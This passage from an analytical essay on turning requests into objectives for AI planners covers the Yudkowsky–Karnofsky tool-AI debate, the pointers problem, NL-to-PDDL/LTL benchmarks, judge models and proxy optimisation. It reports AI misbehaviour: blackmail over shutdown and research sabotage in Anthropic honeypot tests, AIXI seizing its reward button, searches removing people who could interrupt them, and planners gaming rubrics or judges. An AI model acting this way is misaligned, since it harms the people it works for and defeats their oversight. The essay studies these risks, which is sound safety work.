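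This conclusion is too strong for a planner that can choose from only a narrow range of plans. If the hospital's planner can only move existing staff between shifts, a simple objective may be adequate, because every plan it could propose is an ordinary rota. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he sets aside genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". The conclusion holds more strongly as the range of plans widens, and Karnofsky wanted a planner that would take on nearly any subject. A person who reads each proposal will reject the one that blows up the gas main, but if the objective omits most of what that person cares about, the next proposal may be just as bad for a different reason.

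In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argues that wishes have hidden complexity, but that this complexity is finite and learnable, and he uses this against Karnofsky's 90% estimate of catastrophe. In May 2024 he added a note to the 2007 essay, after people had cited it as a claim that machines would struggle to understand human values. His note says the essay is about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much a designer has to get into an AI's goal. A system could correctly predict that the owner would hate the explosion and still rank plans by distance from the building.

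### An objective that can refer only to sense data

Even a complete list of values is no use to a planner that has no way to refer to the things on the list. Yudkowsky raised this problem in connection with AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI receives a stream of sense data, part of which is a reward signal. It considers every program that could have produced the stream so far and gives shorter programs more weight. If we ignore the fact that later actions can depend on later observations, it scores a sequence of actions a as

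V(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, a), summed over all programs q that fit the data so far,

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits and R(q, a) is the total reward that q predicts if AIXI takes those actions. One benefit of such a precise definition is that its faults are open to inspection. By Yudkowsky's account, Hutter came to see, after some discussion, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

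In the comments on the *Reply*, Karnofsky suggested using AIXI's mathematics for a tool. The tool would compute the best policy from Hutter's equation, print it with a fixed routine and answer questions about its effects, and people would adjust the utility function until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that the main problem lies in the first step. The equation refers only to the inputs that each program predicts. Internally, one program might model the universe as atoms, another as quantum fields and another as giant moving paperclips, and the user has no idea which. A designer can replace the reward with any other function of the sense data, but can't put "patients" into the equation, because the programs have no common part that represents them.

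For the hospital, the sense data might be computer records and pictures from a camera above the door. Such a planner could use the objective "Minimise the number of people in the camera's view". A plan that moved the queue around the corner would score as well as one that treated people faster.

Yudkowsky's test case for a solution is the Game of Life, a simulated universe made of a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. The challenge is to specify a program, with unlimited computing power, that would act as if its goal were to make gliders. The program must be free to model its universe in any way that fits its data, so the designer cannot tell it that the universe is a grid and have it look for the pattern there. In 2012 Yudkowsky called this problem unsolved. The Alignment Research Center's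 *Finding gliders in the game of life* later used the same universe, with sensors, to illustrate one approach to picking out such hidden structures. It suggests that the approach would apply equally to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum physics, but its worked example is very simple.

Karnofsky replied that he was not recommending AIXI and that ordinary software overcomes such difficulties all the time. His example was Google Maps, which has limited inputs and does not think as people do, yet makes good predictions about real roads. He is right about Google Maps, but it works because engineers made each entry in its data refer to a particular road. Hibbard similarly notes that human designers built most of the Google self-driving car's model of its surroundings, and that this model covers a small part of what the car's passengers know. He expects future systems to learn models more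 complex than any person's, and designers will then be unable to build in detailed safeguards by hand.

The sense-data problem is therefore manageable for a narrow planner. The hospital can have someone count arrivals at the door, then define the wait from that count. Nobody has written such definitions for a planner that has learned its own model of a whole economy.

### The pointers problem

Hibbard's remedy for faked observations defines utility over the learned model of the environment instead of over the observations. A plan that hid the queue from the camera would then gain nothing, because the model would still include the people in the queue. However, the designer now has to find the part of the model that represents those people.

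John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes the general difficulty. It represents a person as an agent that maximises expected utility and whose world model consists mostly of latent variables, which are things the person infers and does not observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables, since the eyes detect only light. People's values depend on the actual state of these variables, not on anyone's estimate of them. The manager's goal is for patients to wait less, and a false belief that they do would not meet it. The pointers problem is to work out which features of the world, or which variables in another system's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

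Some of these variables correspond to nothing in the world. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, but no AI can improve it if there are no ghosts. Trees, by contrast, are a real pattern that recurs in many places and helps to predict the world, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise them. Waiting in a hospital probably also corresponds to something real, but it is unclear exactly what counts. For example, a patient who goes home to sleep and returns for a morning appointment may or may not be waiting.

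In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country, which is visible only if the picture includes news coverage of mass graves. The person ranks the pictures with that coverage low and doesn't notice the other genocides, so the AI learns a preference for genocides that stay out of the news. Similarly, if the hospital manager ranked pictures of the waiting-time screen, a reward model would learn to favour queues that the computer does not record.

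An obvious remedy is to have the person rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. This works when the person can foresee what the actions will do, as the manager can with late registration, but not when the consequences are too many to follow or the person has no concept for them. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's view of the world. The AI could adopt the person's world model, but then it may predict badly, and a better model may contain nothing that matches what the person cares about.

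This difficulty concerns what a correct objective would be, so better translation from English would not remove it. How much it matters depends on how far the planner's model differs from the user's. The two models could stay close for staffing plans, but they might not for new medicines or economic policy.

### How often language models get the formalisation right

Most experiments avoid the pointers problem, because people have already defined the vocabulary and a language model only has to use it properly. Researchers judge the resulting formalisation by three standards. It parses if software can read it, is solvable if a planner can find a plan for it, and is correct if it matches what the English text asked for.

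Zuo and colleagues showed in 2024 that a PDDL problem file written by a language model can parse and be solvable without being correct. Their benchmark pairs English descriptions with 145,918 PDDL problem files about stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting floor tiles. Of the files that GPT-4o produced, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Anyone who only checked that the planner returned a plan would have missed most of the errors.

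Newer models have almost closed this gap on the same kind of puzzle. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave each model up to three attempts at about 60 problems per run. After a failed attempt, the model received feedback from a parser, a planner, a plan validator and another language model acting as a critic. The ranges below cover prompts with and without a worked example.

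| Model | Puzzles: passed every automatic check | Puzzles: correct | Problems with a quantity to optimise: passed every automatic check | Problems with a quantity to optimise: matched the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50–58% | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98–100% | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 60 tries at the puzzles, which is impressive but still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. The puzzle descriptions are also close in structure to the PDDL the model should produce. A manager who says "shorten the waits" gives a model much less information.

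The last column is more relevant to an advisory planner but harder to interpret. Its 60 problems use PDDL 2.1, and each specifies a quantity to optimise. Rosa and colleagues stress that a file can differ from the reference and still be valid, because a task can be encoded in many ways. But the faults they found include missing or incorrect metric lines, and the metric line determines whether Plan A or Plan B ranks higher. The true error rate could be anywhere from very low to very high, and the automatic checks, which nearly all of the stronger models' files passed, do not narrow that range.

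One way to avoid comparing files is to run the plan. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, had a language model write the domain and problem files from English and let it revise them using planning tools. They then ran each plan in a simulator that had given the model no feedback. The plan worked in 89.6% of 106 problems. Earlier formalisation methods, which they adapted to the task, reached at most 45.3%, and language models that wrote plans directly reached at most 74.5%. A plan passes this test if it reaches the goal, however slowly, so Plan A and Plan B would both pass.

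Scores for temporal logic are lower, although they come from small models. *LTLGuard* (2026) constrains a model to produce grammatical formulas and gives it relevant examples. This raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but raised the share with the right meaning only from 7.1% to about 40%. Quansah and Bonnah trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields and rewarded it for formulas that passed logical checks. About 86% of its formulas were satisfiable, meaning some sequence of events could make them true, and 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. They started from Flan-T5-XL, an older and much smaller model than GPT-5.5, so their result is weak evidence about what the largest models can do.

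One difficulty is grounding, the step that connects a phrase such as "the patient arrives" to a particular symbol. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that existing translators lacked accurate components for this step and depended on input in which placeholders had already replaced such phrases. Its own tests use only 43 templates, so they cover a limited range of sentences. The hospital's mistake is a grounding error. The rule has the right form, "Whenever p happens, q follows within 30 minutes", but p stands for the wrong thing.

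### Checking the objective before the search begins

Parsers and planners catch many errors, such as undeclared objects and missing starting facts. But *SPAR* (2025), a study of PDDL for aerial robots, points out that a solvable file shows only that some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. Quansah and Bonnah also reject temporal logic formulas that nothing could satisfy or that everything satisfies, though the rule about registered patients passes both tests.

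Another language model can compare the formal version with the English, but this check is not yet dependable. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 verdicts from the model they used as a critic and agreed with 13. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Acting on such feedback can make a good file worse. In one set of problems, repair lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of exact matches from 67% to 57%.

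**Translation back into English** lets the manager check the goal without learning a formal language. Quansah and Bonnah's system first uses fixed rules to convert a formula into stiff but exact wording, such as "always, if registered, then eventually treated". A language model then rewrites this as natural prose, using definitions of each term. The model can introduce errors that the fixed rules cannot, such as writing "patients" where the formula covers only registered patients. Even an exact translation may not help, because a busy manager can easily overlook the word "registered" in "Every registered patient is seen within 30 minutes" and think the sentence matches what they asked for.

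**Test cases** can show where the formal objective differs from what the manager wants. The manager describes a few patients and how the objective should judge them, and a program compares those judgements with the objective's output. A patient who stands at the door for an hour and then sees a doctor ten minutes after registering would expose the flaw in measuring waits from registration. But somebody has to think of that patient, because the door queue has always taken 20 minutes and the hospital's records contain no such case. Similarly, the owner of the Outcome Pump would not have written a test about gas explosions.

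**Equivalence checking** covers every case at once. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them, even when they look different on paper, which is why *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) scores translations this way and not by matching text. The standard method for formulas φ and ψ is to test whether anything can satisfy

φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ,

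where "∧" means "and" and "¬" means "not". If nothing can satisfy either, the formulas are equivalent. For PDDL, Zuo and colleagues convert each problem file into a graph, add any goal facts that the file leaves implicit, and check whether the two graphs match once the objects are renamed. They worked out an efficient way to do this for their three kinds of puzzle, and other domains need more work.

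Equivalence checking needs a correct version to compare against, and a manager who had one would not need the translation. It is still useful for comparing two independent attempts. If one model writes the rule for registered patients and another writes it for arrivals, the checker can produce a trace that one rule accepts and the other rejects, such as a patient who waits 65 minutes at the door and 20 minutes after registering. This is the situation in Plan B, and the checker finds it before the search for plans begins. If both models make the same mistake, the checker will not detect it.

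**Asking the user questions** is the only one of these checks that can add information missing from the original request. The separating trace makes a good question because the manager can say whether that patient's wait is acceptable without reading any logic. Another question is whether the triage doctor's first assessment ends the wait. If it does, Plan A may satisfy a rule that it now violates. Rosa and colleagues gave their models the whole description at once and didn't let them converse with the user, but they expect such conversation to be especially valuable when requests are informal or incomplete.

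A planner could generate thousands of questions about one staffing plan, but the manager will answer perhaps ten with any care, so the difficulty is choosing which to ask. Comparing several candidate objectives helps to find the questions that affect the choice of plan, as long as one of the candidates is right about the point at issue. If every candidate measures waiting time from registration, the planner has no reason to ask whether it should be measured from arrival at the door.

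## Letting a language model interpret the goal

A hospital manager could also skip formal languages and type "shorten the waits" into a language model. A current model may well count time at the door as part of the wait without asking, because it has learned from large amounts of text what people mean by waiting. The planner could then use the model to judge each staffing plan against the manager's words. Whether this makes formalisation unnecessary depends on how much of the job the model does.

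Besides knowing what the manager means, the model has to score any plan reliably, with a number or verdict that a program can use. That score drives the system only if it determines what the system does. A model could know that patients hate queuing at the door and still give Plan B full marks. It could also score both plans correctly while another program chose the rota by cost. In Karnofsky's pseudocode, the first line needs both the knowledge and the score, and the loop makes the score drive the system by keeping whichever plan scores highest.

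### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

For years Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) stressed how complex human values are. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should make them more optimistic.

Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values and an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome. Such an AI may be no help to a developer, since it might lie or stay silent. The developer needs a function that could, at least in principle, be connected to a program that maximises it. Barnett called the problem of obtaining this function the value identification problem. He held that MIRI's writers had presented it as hard in its own right, in addition to the problem of making an AI care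 about the result.

Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving this problem. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what users intended, even when their literal words meant something else. Anyone could read its answers. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use the replies as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He thought this standard was fair because Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump requires only the judgements that the pump's owner would make. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that alignment as a whole was easy.

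### The genie that knows but doesn't care

MIRI's usual answer to this kind of optimism is "the genie knows, but doesn't care", a slogan from a 2013 essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. Bensinger considered telling a young AI to become friendly once it is clever enough to understand the word. He objected that somebody has to code that instruction before the AI knows what "friendly" means. The AI may later learn exactly what its programmers intended, but it will keep pursuing whatever their imperfect code specified. As Barnett points out, this genie obeys the letter of its objective and ignores the intention behind it.

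Yudkowsky made the same distinction in the discussion under Barnett's essay. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and getting anything specific into them is already difficult. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. A working machine would use them, but having them doesn't make it possible to build one.

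Bensinger asked what developers would gain by asking an AI questions they could already ask a person. With an advisory planner, the gain is that a language model can assess thousands of plans, consulting the hospital's records for each one, while a manager can carefully assess perhaps ten.

Speed does not help if the scores are slightly wrong, and Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, worried that they would be. He predicted trouble if anyone found GPT-4's concept of "moral" and had a powerful AI optimise for it as strongly as it could. He thought the hard part of specifying values was finding a concept that stays good under very strong optimisation, and he did not think people's answers to ethical dilemmas contain one.

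### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the argument is about history. Barnett quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares described the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and explained that Mickey had left most of what he cared about out of his instructions.

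Bensinger replied that the sentence from 2016 describes a programmer who finds the part of an AI that models a person's preferences and connects it to the AI's goals. Soares pointed out that he had written in the same paper's abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He estimated that directing an AI at any chosen goal is more than 80% of the problem, which leaves less than 20% for choosing the right goal. On this evidence, MIRI's writers did see a real difficulty in specifying values, as Barnett claims, but considered it the smaller of the two problems, as they maintain.

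Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people at general science. Barnett suspects that they therefore expected such an AI to arrive too late to help with specifying goals. Because it arrived earlier, someone who builds a planner today can start with a component that can interpret "friendly" fairly well. The 2013 essay did not allow for that. Bensinger now considers some of the essay's points false or confusingly written, including the assumption that programmers could give an AI a hand-written utility function.

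The disagreements about the world are harder to settle. One is how good a value function has to be. Barnett considered ordinary human judgement sufficient to avoid catastrophe, and he asked his critics to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but models would still be unable to do by 2028. As a test, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with the indirect proposals researchers have since made, such as having an AI work out what people would want after long reflection. This dispute hardly matters for a staffing plan, which does not require a theory of the long-term future, but it does matter for the planner Karnofsky wanted, which would take requests about nearly anything.

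People also disagree about whether current models are already driven by what they know. One commenter asked how anybody could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them. In a separate reply to Barnett, Wentworth, who formulated the pointers problem, described an imaginary machine that simulates the physics of countless possible universes, keeps those that match its data, and uses them to predict text. It would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4, but it would represent only particles, with no concept of human values that anyone could connect to a goal. His example shows that good answers alone cannot establish what drives a system. Language models probably don't resemble this machine, though, because they have nowhere near the computing power to predict text from physics.

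One speaker in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue, is more optimistic. The speaker observes that very few possible programs can write fluent English, yet training found one, and sees no barrier in principle to learning a "good person" function from data in the same way. But a commenter on Barnett's essay had noted that as a model's picture of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to specify in terms of that picture, including the wrong ones. Training favours the right goal only if it is easier to specify than the wrong goals that would earn the same rewards.

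Experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offer some evidence about the difference between what a model knows and what motivates it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used "honeypot" tests, fictional situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Changing the name presumably did not change what the model knew about sabotage, so something other than its knowledge affected its behavior.

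### From a written text to a training signal

Developers now train models towards objectives written in ordinary prose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. Karnofsky, who in 2012 had favoured a tool with no overarching goal, is one of its listed authors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. The document also contains a few absolute rules, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

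A written set of principles cannot train a model by itself, because training needs examples or numbers. Constitutional AI, as TDWI (2026) describes it, has two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and writes a better one, sometimes repeating this several times. Developers then train the model on the final versions. In the second phase, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, the judge, picks the one that fits the principles better.

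The judge's choices can become numbers through the same formula that developers use for human choices. Suppose the judge prefers answer x to answer y in 90% of comparisons. A reward model R that matches this must satisfy

R(x) − R(y) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

Reinforcement learning then makes answers with a high R more likely. In this phase the constitution affects the model only through the judge's choices, so a sentence that the judge overlooks has no effect.

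A grading rubric is a more rigid version of the same idea. It divides the text into separate criteria, each with a weight w. The judge gives the answer a mark m of 0 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of w × m.

Anthropic also has Claude produce training material from the constitution, including documents that explain it, conversations where it is relevant, suitable answers, and rankings of possible answers. Kutasov and colleagues describe one such process. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations where a user needs advice on a hard problem. Claude drafted the user's message, improved it, and wrote a reply after being told to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply.

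The result is still a formal objective in the sense that a program can apply it to any plan without a person interpreting it. But the rule is now spread across the parameters of a language model, where nobody can read it. The manager can still try test cases, but equivalence checking no longer works because there is no formula to compare.

### How judge models fail

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, a language-model judge worked as intended but still produced a weak training signal. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI faced a honeypot much like those in the tests, and used the judge to remove every conversation in which the AI misbehaved. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that passed this filter made little difference. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

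| Training data added | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals that the judge had passed | 15% |
| Refusals written under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then passed by the judge | about 3% |
| The same kind of refusals, nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

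The judge checked whether the AI had given in to the temptation, and in every conversation it passed, the AI had not. But these conversations often didn't explain why the AI refused, and the developers had not asked the judge to look for an explanation. A planner's judge could go wrong in the same way if it checked whether a plan meets the manager's request but not how.

The researchers also tried filtering the conversations with their usual reward model, but this worked even less well. They believe the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. A model that grades another model is likely to miss the same things if both had the same kind of training.

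The last row of the table bears on the difference between knowing the constitution and being driven to follow it. Sonnet 4, which took the bait in 22% of tests, did the rewriting, so it could apply the constitution well when given the relevant section. Training on those rewrites changed its behaviour. The developer ran these tests on its own models, in invented situations, but the difference between 19% and 1% is too large to dismiss as noise.

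Training a model directly against a measure can also make the measure less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on separate automated audits, which left the developers with a better score but less able to detect the problem. Kutasov and colleagues mention a similar risk with documents about the constitution, which a model may memorise without adopting the values in them.

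Language models used as judges can disagree with people even about simple facts. Rosa and colleagues used one as a critic of planning files, and it matched their own verdicts less often than it would have by accepting every file. The sample is small, and newer models may do better.

Rubrics have their own weakness, because an answer can satisfy some criteria through wording alone. Suppose the hospital's rubric gives five points if a plan shortens the total wait, three if its description addresses patient safety, and two if it states the cost. Plan B makes the wait longer, but earns five points because its description includes two extra sentences about safety and cost. That ties it with Plan A, which saves patients 15 minutes but has a description that mentions neither. If the planner writes the descriptions and its training rewards high scores, it will learn to add those sentences.

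Soares recalled an argument by Yudkowsky that takes this further. An AI might be unsure whether its objective is what people value or what people rate highly. It could find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing whether they reward it. They would, so the AI would conclude that its objective is what people rate highly. The same test works on a judge model, and is easier to run because a judge can mark millions of attempts.

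### A language model in the first line of the program

Karnofsky called for a "human-quality" function to turn the user's request into a scoring rule. Language models now come close to that for everyday requests, and Barnett's argument supports Karnofsky on this point. A model that counts time from when a patient arrives at the door has avoided the mistake in every formal version of the hospital's goal.

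The model can write a scoring rule once, which the manager and a programmer check before the search begins, but the rule covers only what somebody thought to include. Alternatively, the planner can send every plan to the model for a score. This can account for things that nobody listed, such as ambulances turned away at busy times, but the model's mistakes are hard to find in advance. A hospital could combine the two methods by defining the clock and a few absolute limits in ordinary code, and having the model look for anything else that people would object to.

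The manager could also give the reason for the request, as Anthropic does in its constitution. The instruction "Count from arrival" settles only when the wait starts, while the reason "We want people in pain to see a doctor sooner" also counts against greeting patients for ten seconds and then leaving them for an hour. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons helped in training. They could plausibly also help a judge that reads them while scoring staffing plans, but this is untested.

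A language model's judgment depends on its input as much as on its knowledge. Karnofsky's program scores the predicted outcome, so the language model should evaluate the world model's predictions, not a description the planner wrote to get a high score. Even then, it can judge only what the predictions include, so it would miss the unreported genocides in Wentworth's example.

The scoring model has to report its assessment honestly, but it doesn't have to care about patients, so its task is easier than that of an agent trusted to run the hospital. Whether its reports are honest depends on what its training rewarded. An advisory planner therefore still needs some of the alignment work that the MIRI writers had in mind, though for a narrower purpose.

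The loop places the greatest demands on the judge. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an earlier dialogue, an optimist describes systems built on language models as "a statistical mirror of human common sense", and contrasts them with a program that maximizes some arbitrary function. Karnofsky's loop is a program that maximizes a function, even when a language model supplies that function. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad but mistakenly gets full marks from the judge. If a manager submits ten plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them is such a plan. The trillion combinations of forty staffing decisions would include about 100 million of them, and the loop has no way to distinguish them from the good plans.

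## Searching for a plan when the objective is imperfect

When a few bad plans can get the highest possible score, the result depends on how many plans the planner examines and how it chooses among them. Karnofsky's loop examines every plan, but a practical planner can examine only a tiny fraction. If it chooses a harmful plan, the harm to patients is the same whether a manager approves the plan and staff carry it out or a machine carries it out.

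### Finding a plan without trying them all

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky explains that he would start designing Google Maps with A*, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network. A* builds routes outward from the starting point. At each step it extends the unfinished route with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* returns the cheapest route there is.

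On a large map this can take too long. Weighted A* uses f = g + w × h instead, where w is above 1, so it favours routes that look close to the destination. It usually finishes sooner, and its route costs at most w times as much as the cheapest one.

Suppose an ambulance can reach the hospital by a bridge or by the ring road. The bridge is 4 minutes away and 6 minutes from the hospital, while the ring road is 8 minutes away and 3 minutes from the hospital. If the estimates are exact, A* compares 4 + 6 = 10 with 8 + 3 = 11 and takes the bridge. With w = 2, weighted A* compares 4 + 12 = 16 with 8 + 6 = 14 and takes the ring road, which is a minute slower.

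The guarantee covers only what the program's objective includes. Here the ambulance loses one minute and could not lose more than ten. But if the ring road passes a school and the objective omits danger to pedestrians, nothing limits how much more dangerous the chosen route is.

Both methods need a good estimate of how far an unfinished plan is from the goal, and hard problems often lack one. For example, nobody has a perfect measure of the distance between two positions of a Rubik's Cube. A program can check whether a sequence of turns solves the cube and count the turns, but in 2012 computer scientists still could not compute the shortest solution for every position. A planner that does better than people at such problems has to write its own programs, so Yudkowsky expects its answers to be good but not optimal, and to depend on which solutions it can easily invent as well as on the objective.

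In the hospital, a planner that edits today's rota one shift at a time may never find late registration. A planner with the same flawed objective that can rearrange every step of a patient's visit might find it within seconds. Checking the objective is therefore not enough to tell which of its flaws the search will reach, and this is hardest to predict when the planner has devised the search itself.

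### Harm from a search that only answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that ordinary software is a poor model for a safe superintelligence. Spreadsheets and flight controls often fail to do what their programmers intended, but they are too weak to threaten humanity.

Bostrom worries partly that a powerful search may return an answer that meets the user's formal criterion of success in a way nobody intended. If the user then follows the plan or builds the proposed device, the damage is the same as if the AI had acted itself.

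His examples come from evolutionary search, in which a program generates many designs, tests them and varies the best. Researchers used it to design electronic circuits and tested each design on real, reconfigurable hardware. One circuit, which had to distinguish between frequencies, worked without a clock, a component that engineers normally consider necessary. The researchers estimated that it was ten to a hundred times smaller than a human engineer's version would have been. Another search, which had to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers.

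These cases show that even a weak search can find solutions people would not have considered, and that a search exploits whatever its designers test the solutions on. The oscillator could pick up real radio signals because the researchers tested real circuits. An advisory planner tests its plans in a world model, so it is likely to exploit the model's errors, and the plan that scores best in the model may fail when the hospital tries it.

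Bostrom also worries, as Tallinn does, about what happens while the search is running. A sophisticated search has to plan its own work, and it might find that the surest way to get an answer is to start by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Bostrom thinks a program would need a model of the world roughly as rich as a human adult's before it could come up with such a plan. Given this risk, he suggests it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its values kept separate from its beliefs so that people can inspect them, than to let one emerge haphazardly from a search.

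Participants in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, raised several objections. One participant pointed to general-purpose constraint solvers, programs that search for a solution that meets a list of conditions. Anyone can pause such a program, examine its state and predict its next steps exactly, even without knowing what answer it will reach. The participant thought that only opaque searches, such as those that use neural networks, could create an agent within the search. This argument is reassuring about rota software, but not about the most capable general planners available today, which are neural networks.

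Another participant suggested giving the program a fixed energy budget, enforced by a circuit breaker. This would stop a search from expanding into other computers, as long as the search could not get around the breaker. But the search could still find a harmful answer within the budget.

In its notes, the reading group also questions whether a useful tool has to search for plans at all. A user could describe a plan, and the tool could describe the plan's major consequences, selecting its output for accuracy and not for its effect on the world. A hospital that already has Plan A and Plan B in mind needs little more than this. But the tool would not propose plans that nobody at the hospital has thought of, which is the main attraction of a planner.

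### Whether most effective plans are dangerous

Bensinger claims that most plans that would achieve a sufficiently hard goal are dangerous, whoever carries them out. Suppose the goal is to have working copies of human brains running on computers within five years. Nearly any plan for this would go better with more money, more computers and fewer people able to interfere. A plan picked at random from all those that would work would probably include steps to secure these advantages at other people's expense, even if the planner had no hostile motive.

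Armstrong describes a similar tendency in *Tools versus agents*. He imagines a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, and so on through the population. People would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop following it, so the plan would fail, and a tool that predicts this would not propose it. For the same reason, the tool would favour plans that people cannot stop once they have begun, or do not want to stop until it is too late.

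The AI is also one of the resources available to its user, and often the most powerful one. *Tools want to become agents* argues that for almost any goal, a tool's best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit, and could be a side effect of a complicated proposal.

Armstrong's argument depends on how the planner scores plans. A commenter in the reading group suggested that the planner could reason as if it had complete control over the people carrying out the plan. It would then assume that they finish every plan they start, so a plan would gain nothing by being hard to stop. The plan to kill Abdul might score highest, but the manager would see at once what was wrong with it. The commenter added that the user must never name an AI to carry out the plan. Under this scoring rule, a plan can still do harm that the user fails to notice,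 but the planner has not selected it for hiding that harm.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed limiting what the planner knows. A mathematical oracle would receive some axioms, a statement to prove or disprove, and descriptions of its own code and an idealised computer. It would return to its initial state after each problem. It would have almost no basis for a plan involving people. Another commenter replied that the oracle would be as limited in its usefulness as in its knowledge, and would become potentially dangerous once its users gave it enough specific knowledge about the earth and humans. A hospital planner needs to know about patients and staff, but it can do without most other knowledge about the earth and humans.

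Bensinger's claim is also about a plan chosen at random from all effective plans, and no real planner chooses that way. A planner that has learned from people's plans will start with similar ones, and most things people do to reach their goals are not catastrophic. But the harder the goal, the fewer ordinary plans achieve it, and the further the search must move from what people would propose. The claim is implausible for a staffing plan but much harder to dismiss for a goal that humanity has failed to reach. Nobody has counted the dangerous plans for any such goal, so the claim rests on power and resources being useful for almost every purpose.

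### When a better score makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically how optimising an incomplete objective does harm. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the program's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. This objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the program can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

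In their example, a website ranks content for its users. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. When the program optimises only revenue and engagement quality, U rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

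A version for the hospital needs only two attributes, speed and thoroughness of care. As before, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the planner's objective includes only speed.

| Speed | Thoroughness | True utility (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The proxy improves in every row. True utility peaks at about 14.1, when speed and thoroughness are equal, and by the last row the hospital is worse off than when it started.

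The main theorem identifies when this must happen. Write C(s) ≤ 0 for the condition that resources allow the state s. For each level of utility u, consider the set of possible states that are worth at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

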